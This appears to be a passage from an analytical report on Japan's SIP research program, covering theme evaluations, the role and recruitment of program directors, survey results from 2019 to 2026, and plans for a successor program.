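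The third line of research was on automatic negotiation. If a manufacturer and a supplier each use AI to manage orders, the two systems serve different interests and may describe the same goods differently. The researchers worked on common vocabularies and on procedures such systems could use to reach terms that suit both sides. NEC, Oki Electric and Toyota Tsusho took part in a supply-chain project, while Keio University and the research institute RIKEN worked on health care. The negotiation research ended in fiscal 2020, the year of the second phase's stage gate, while the other two lines continued until 2022. From fiscal 2021, the human-interaction work had new final targets and designated people responsible for putting its results into use.

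### Twelve A grades

In February 2023 a working group evaluated all 12 themes of the second phase. It judged how far each had met its five-year goals and how likely its results were to be used. It drew on evidence from specialist reviewers and site visits. The group heard three themes at each of four meetings and agreed on its findings at a fifth. Ryo Sudo, who chaired the 14-member group, also oversaw SIP as its program supervisor, so the evaluation was not fully independent.

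The Governing Board adopted the results on March 2, a week before Nakamura's closing presentation to the board and three weeks before Anzai's. The Cabinet Office then published the results. The scale had seven grades, from S at the top to B at the bottom. An A, the fourth grade, meant that a theme had broadly achieved what it had planned.

Every theme received an A, even deep-sea mineral exploration, which had not yet lifted mud from 6,000 meters. The evaluators saw no prospect of practical use for that theme yet. The grades don't distinguish strong themes from weak ones, so the comments are more useful.

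| Theme and director | What the evaluators praised | What worried them |
|---|---|---|
| AI Hospital, Nakamura | Cooperation with the Japan Medical Association; clear goals; the director's management | Whether the platform could become a viable company; no convincing plan for national use; weak comparison with foreign systems |
| Cyberspace technology, Anzai | Some goals exceeded; research approaching world level; joint leadership by the director and deputies | Too few organizations on the platform; unclear benefits from sharing data; little benefit from combining the theme's own projects |
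| Automated driving, Kuzumaki | Technology among the best in the world; good separation of cooperative and competitive work | SIP's role as carmakers moved quickly; newcomers from other industries; signal technology that might be used only in Japan |

The evaluators praised the management of all three themes, and their main concerns were about what would happen after SIP funding ended. The board had already raised this concern about AI Hospital in February 2019, less than a year into the work. It gave the theme an S, the highest grade, but asked for a more concrete plan to bring the results into use, according to the Cabinet Office's record. It also warned that the theme would need changes to insurance coverage and medical fees. Four years later, the evaluators asked for new rules on sharing health data and serious government action, neither of which was in Nakamura's power.

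The evaluators traced some problems to the start of the phase, before the directors had much influence. The energy theme under Takao Kashiwagi had begun with too many topics that did not fit together. They wrote that the director could not bear the whole burden because the topics had been poorly selected. The Cabinet Office's April 2018 description of the theme already ranged from carbon recycling to wireless power transmission. Directors could revise such descriptions in their research plans, but they had to start from a list that the board had approved the day before it began looking for directors.

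## How the model was judged and changed, 2019–2026

Besides grading themes, the Governing Board reviews SIP's rules and organization as a whole, which it calls system evaluation. It adopted such reviews in 2019, 2021 and 2026. Each time, a working group drawn mainly from companies and universities collected opinions and drafted the findings. Most of the people it consulted were running SIP or doing research SIP funded. Their answers are good evidence of how the director's job worked in practice, but weaker evidence that another arrangement would have worked worse.

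### Authority without DARPA's consequences

For the 2019 evaluation of the first phase, the working group questioned about 80 people and also met the directors in a closed session.

The evaluators approved of keeping directors separate from researchers, arguing that a research leader who also ran the whole theme would struggle to judge it objectively. They also concluded that Japan had enough outsiders who could manage a program from research to everyday use, which some people had doubted when SIP began. That conclusion looks optimistic given that only 15 people applied for 12 posts in the 2018 call.

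The evaluators were less happy with the job itself. SIP's designers had looked to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, when they created the post. The evaluators described DARPA's managers as able to decide everything from the top down but required to resign if things go badly. SIP's directors had less power and less responsibility, and some had ended up mainly as brokers between interested parties. The evaluators cited no DARPA programs, so the contrast is rough. They found a similar lack of consequences for whole themes. None of the first phase's 11 themes had ended early, despite some harsh reviews, and SIP had no clear procedure for ending one.

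Many people also told the evaluators that they did not know exactly what a director was responsible for. Research leaders had contracts with the management agency, and a director's instructions sometimes conflicted with the agency's restrictions. Sub-directors understood their role in different ways. Some delivered harsh criticism on the director's behalf, while others mainly spoke up for their own field.

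SIP's founders did not require program directors to work full time because they thought it would be hard to find people who could both take a detached view of a whole theme and drive it forward energetically. ImPACT, a program for riskier research that began at about the same time, had full-time managers. By 2019, a good number of SIP's directors were working close to full time. The evaluators wanted better terms for them, but warned that requiring full-time work could make good candidates extremely hard to find.

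Directors who were company executives could often use their employers' staff, but those who were professors had trouble finding assistants or even an office. Cabinet Office officials were supposed to help, but many people complained that these officials changed posts too often or knew too little about the subject. The evaluators suggested that the management agency could employ the director in some form and provide dedicated staff for all five years.

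They also thought it practically impossible for a director to persuade ministries to change regulations without help from higher up. Only 38% of respondents had worked on regulatory reform, although some themes may not have needed it.

The evaluators wanted more control over directors in one respect. They considered it very important that the board evaluate directors every year, because directors had far more power than the heads of other research programs. Many directors said that the board's criticism had helped them persuade researchers to accept cuts, but they complained that the board did not properly explain its grades and that a good grade did not always bring more money.

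The OECD reached similar conclusions in 2020. It called the directors' strong leadership key to success, but found that coordination could take a great deal of work. The director of automated driving had to attend more than 200 meetings in five years, even with five full-time staff at the Cabinet Office and ten at NEDO. Directors' pay seemed too low for the work and experience involved, but government pay rules limited it. The officials in charge of each theme changed every two or three years. SIP could not change that custom, so it named the responsible officials in each research plan, which is unusual in Japan.

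The OECD also described a theme in which the education and industry ministries kept their teams separate. The theme received a poor evaluation and had to change its governance, so having a program director was not always enough to make ministries work together. Part of the OECD's list of weaknesses comes directly from the 2019 evaluation, so the two documents are not fully independent evidence.

### The 2021 survey

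The second review had a larger sample. The Cabinet Office's *Interim System Evaluation of the Second Phase of SIP* (2021) reports replies from 232 of 327 people (71%). Nearly half the replies came from research leaders and about a quarter from ministries. The review also included two-hour interviews with all 12 directors, the management agencies and three outside experts.

| Question | Appropriate or fairly appropriate | Inappropriate or fairly inappropriate | Don't know |
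|---|---|---|---|
| Directors' authority | 86% | 6% | 8% |
| How CSTI sets themes and chooses directors | 79% | 11% | 10% |
| Support for directors | 76% | 3% | 21% |
| How the Governing Board operates | 71% | 18% | 11% |
| Time allowed for planning | 46% | 30% | 25% |

The second question combined two subjects, so the 79% does not show what respondents thought of the choice of directors alone. The figure for planning time is low partly because a quarter of respondents had no opinion. Among the rest, about 60% thought the time was adequate. Still, planning time had one of the two lowest scores in the survey, along with a new rule that made companies match public money in some projects.

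The evaluators recommended at least three months between a director's appointment and the completion of the research plan. Directors would use that time for SIP-funded studies of patents, rival technologies and feasibility. Economists and other specialists in how new technology is adopted would take part from the start.

Approval of directors' authority was high, but some respondents complained about how directors used it. One wrote that researchers heard nothing back and had no idea what the director was thinking, according to the Cabinet Office's *Materials for the Third Meeting of the Working Group* (2021). Others said that board decisions rarely reached the laboratories. The evaluators asked directors to talk to research leaders more often and to make more use of their sub-directors.

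The working group was less receptive to complaints about the board. In Yuichiro Anzai's cyberspace theme, 35% of respondents disapproved of how the board operated, as did 39% in the theme on biotechnology and agriculture. The working group noticed that dissatisfaction was highest in themes with poor grades, and for that reason decided not to examine the board's conduct or the division of the budget any further. Poor grades may well have made people resentful, but the same pattern would appear if the board had misjudged some themes, and the working group did not try to determine which had happened. The numbers were also small, with only 20 replies from the cyberspace theme.

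### Trying out candidates before appointing them

The third phase's longer preparation began in December 2021, when the board chose 15 possible themes. The Cabinet Office then invited research ideas and received 971, including 384 from universities and 292 from companies.

A three-week call for candidate directors followed in April 2022. Applicants normally needed five years' experience of managing large projects that joined industry, government and universities. They also had to know the relevant markets and regulations and be able to set out a vision for the whole theme. According to the Cabinet Office's May 2022 paper on the candidates, each of the 15 successful applicants then had to chair a task force of ministries, agencies and experts. They also had to narrow down the ideas and commission small studies of whether these would work technically, make money and win public acceptance. The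 result was a draft plan for five years of research.

This reversed the order of 2018, when directors took over themes the board had just approved. It also gave the board several months to watch the candidates at work before appointing them.

In January 2023 the board settled on 14 themes. A second call for directors followed in February, and in March the board gave all 14 posts to people who had been candidates in 2022. Anyone else would have had to compete with a person who had spent months writing the plan. The Cabinet Office's account of the selection does not give the number of applicants, so it is unclear whether any candidate had a rival.

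Eight of the 14 directors came from universities and four from companies. Masaaki Mochimaru came from a national research institute, and Yoshiyuki Sankai was both a professor at the University of Tsukuba and chief executive of the robotics company Cyberdyne. Companies had supplied about half the directors in the first phase and five of the 11 chosen in April 2018, so industry's share fell. The decline is a little surprising because quite a few people had told the 2019 evaluators that company managers suited the job best, given their experience with schedules and costs.

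None of the 14 themes is specifically about AI. The board had considered one on the safe use of AI and data, and Yasuyuki Miyamoto of the Tokyo Institute of Technology had led its feasibility study, but it was the only one of the 15 that did not go ahead. AI and related technology instead come into broader themes:

- Ryozo Nagai, president of Jichi Medical University, directs integrated health care, which uses medical data to build digital models of patients and their treatment.
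- Sankai directs robots that work alongside people.
- Mochimaru directs the virtual economy.

Automated driving also became part of something wider. After two Toyota executives, its successor theme on mobility went to a transport researcher, Haruo Ishida.

### What lasted from the first phase

In March 2023 the board received a follow-up study of the first phase's 11 themes, three years after most of them had ended. A working group had interviewed directors and research leaders. In its summary, the Cabinet Office reported progress toward practical use in all 11 themes but divided them into three groups.

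The first group had already produced large economic or social effects. It included automated driving and the energy theme under Shigeru Muraki, an adviser at Tokyo Gas. The energy theme had developed ways to burn ammonia in power stations, and by 2023 companies were preparing a large test of a 20% ammonia fuel mix at a coal-fired plant. The second group, which included disaster response and structural materials, had passed its results on to SIP's second phase. The third group, which included the design and manufacturing theme under Naoya Sasaki of Hitachi, had produced few direct results but had trained people and built networks.

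The evaluators attributed much of the first group's success to its directors, who had responded to evaluations by concentrating on fewer projects. But the manufacturing theme had also cut projects, and the evaluators blamed its limited results partly on those cuts. Concentrating on fewer projects therefore cannot fully explain the first group's success. Results presumably also depend on which projects a director keeps and whether anyone is ready to buy what they produce.

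Some of the success was also provisional. The evaluators expected the map company that grew out of SIP's automated driving project to have sales of ¥10 billion in 2030, an estimate based partly on interviews. In the year to March 2026, its sales were just over half that amount.

The evaluators thought SIP should all along have been doing most of what they recommended, such as working with ministries on regulation from the start. It had not, because participants had misunderstood the program's purpose or failed to agree on details. The evaluators warned that the third phase's new rules could turn out to be *e ni kaita mochi* ("a picture of a rice cake"), a Japanese expression for a plan that looks good but has no practical use.

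### The European alternative

Hideaki Shiroyama, a public policy scholar at the University of Tokyo, compared SIP with the European Union's research missions in *Transformative STI Policy*, a slide presentation for the Tokyo Foundation for Policy Research. The missions have similar aims, such as making 100 cities climate-neutral by 2030. The EU considered hiring program directors from outside but decided against it because outsiders could not have handled its internal bureaucracy. It made deputy heads of its own departments mission managers instead. Outside experts sat on advisory boards, which had the most influence while the EU was defining the missions.

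The comparison shows that a senior official can fill the director's role instead of an outsider. A senior official knows how to get a bureaucracy to act, while someone from Toyota or a university hospital knows the technology and its users but needs help with the ministries. Shiroyama therefore listed support for outside directors, and the career paths of the officials who work with them, among Japan's unsolved problems. He also saw advantages and disadvantages in running a separate program from the Cabinet Office, since someone still has to coordinate it with the ministries' own programs. He did not measure whether the European or the Japanese method produces better results.

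### The 2026 evaluation

The most recent review is the Cabinet Office's *Interim System Evaluation of the Third Phase of SIP* (2026), which the board adopted on March 19. Its survey ran from November 2025 to January 2026 and drew 166 replies. Directors sent 12 of these and sub-directors sent 26. Ministries sent only 11, compared with 56 in 2021, so the survey is a poor guide to how ministries see the directors.

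The working group was not independent either. Its 11 members included Tomokazu Nambu, then SIP's program supervisor, and Ryo Sudo, who had held that post in 2023.

About 90% of respondents approved of concentrating authority in the director. The evaluators give only this rounded figure, in their comments on budgeting. It does not show that support had grown since 2021, because the charts in the 2026 evaluation leave out people who answered "don't know," and the 2021 figure would have been 94% on that basis.

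In written comments, some respondents raised the problems of 2019 again. One director, after three years in the job, suggested letting directors and key researchers work on SIP full time and giving every project led by an academic a second leader in charge of putting the results to use. Another respondent hoped SIP would last long enough for the title of director to help a person's career, so that capable mid-career people would want it. A third thought even the longer planning period had been too short, because it took so long to sign contracts with the firms that carried out the feasibility studies.

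The evaluators proposed several changes for SIP's successor:

| Subject | Third phase | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Director's term | Three years, renewable | Up to five years, renewable once, taking into account time in similar posts elsewhere |
| Recruitment | Open call in principle | A way to find the people each theme really needs, in Japan or abroad |
| Length of a theme | Five years | Three to five years |
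| New research topics | The board approves changes to the plan | The director can add topics more freely, or CSTI provides extra money |
| Evaluation | Yearly, with part of the budget at stake | Regular advice, with no budget changes until a midterm review |

The proposed term limit seems to allow a director up to ten years, which would still restrict some people. Shoichi Ishii, for example, became acting director of the first phase's marine theme in 2016 and was chosen to lead the third phase's marine theme in 2023.

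Recruiting abroad would have a precedent, since Yusuke Nakamura was working in Chicago when the board chose him. The evaluators did not say whether they would also consider foreigners, whom the 2019 call had excluded.

Other proposals were less definite. The evaluators wanted better incentives and support for directors, and a review of the third phase's conflict-of-interest system, including its outside committee. They were particularly concerned about directors from industry, whose employers support them and may want to take part in the research. They also suggested appointing younger researchers as assistants to directors, to train them for the job.

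The biggest change would be to evaluation. The evaluators argued that detailed control slowed the work down, and one respondent complained of preparing a lot of paperwork after less than two years of actual research. They wanted the program supervisor's team to follow each theme throughout the year and give advice. At the midterm review, the board could then make much larger changes to a theme's aims and budget than it does now. The document proposes abolishing yearly evaluations in one part but keeping them as progress checks in another.

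The survey offers only limited support for this. Among respondents with an opinion, 79% thought the evaluation system was appropriate, although research promotion agencies were much more critical of some parts of it. One director wrote that the stage gates had helped in making calm decisions based on outside criticism.

The proposal also departs from the 2019 evaluation, which treated yearly reviews as a necessary check on powerful directors. Directors would gain more freedom to change course, and the board would give up its yearly power over their budgets. The supervisor's team might notice problems sooner than it would through a yearly review, but people who spend the year helping a theme may find it harder to recommend cutting its budget.

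### Plans for SIP's successor

The third phase is continuing. Its directors' first three-year terms were due to end in spring 2026, and their reappointment was on the agenda for a closed part of the board's February meeting, according to the Cabinet Office's *Minutes of the 161st Governing Board Meeting* (2026). In March, the board divided ¥30.4 billion among the themes for fiscal 2026. Nagai's health care theme received ¥2.7 billion, according to the Cabinet Office's *Implementation Policy for SIP in Fiscal 2026* (2026).

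On July 23, 2026, the board created a study group to plan the next program. The meeting lasted six minutes, according to the Cabinet Office's *Minutes of the 168th Governing Board Meeting* (2026). The group is to recommend research fields and work out the program's basic structure, including how to divide the budget and what should happen to projects after SIP funding ends. It is also to consider links with national security and with the 17 fields in the government's growth strategy. The Cabinet Office's notice about the group gives a non-exhaustive list of topics, which does not include the choice of directors or their terms.

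According to the notice, the group is to meet three times between September and November, and the board is to choose candidate themes in December 2026. In the third phase, that step came 16 months before research began. If the interval is the same, the next program would start in April 2028, just after the third phase ends.

The term limit was not yet a rule when the board created the group. According to the notice, SIP's operational guidelines were last revised in October 2024, 17 months before the board adopted the evaluation that proposed the limit.
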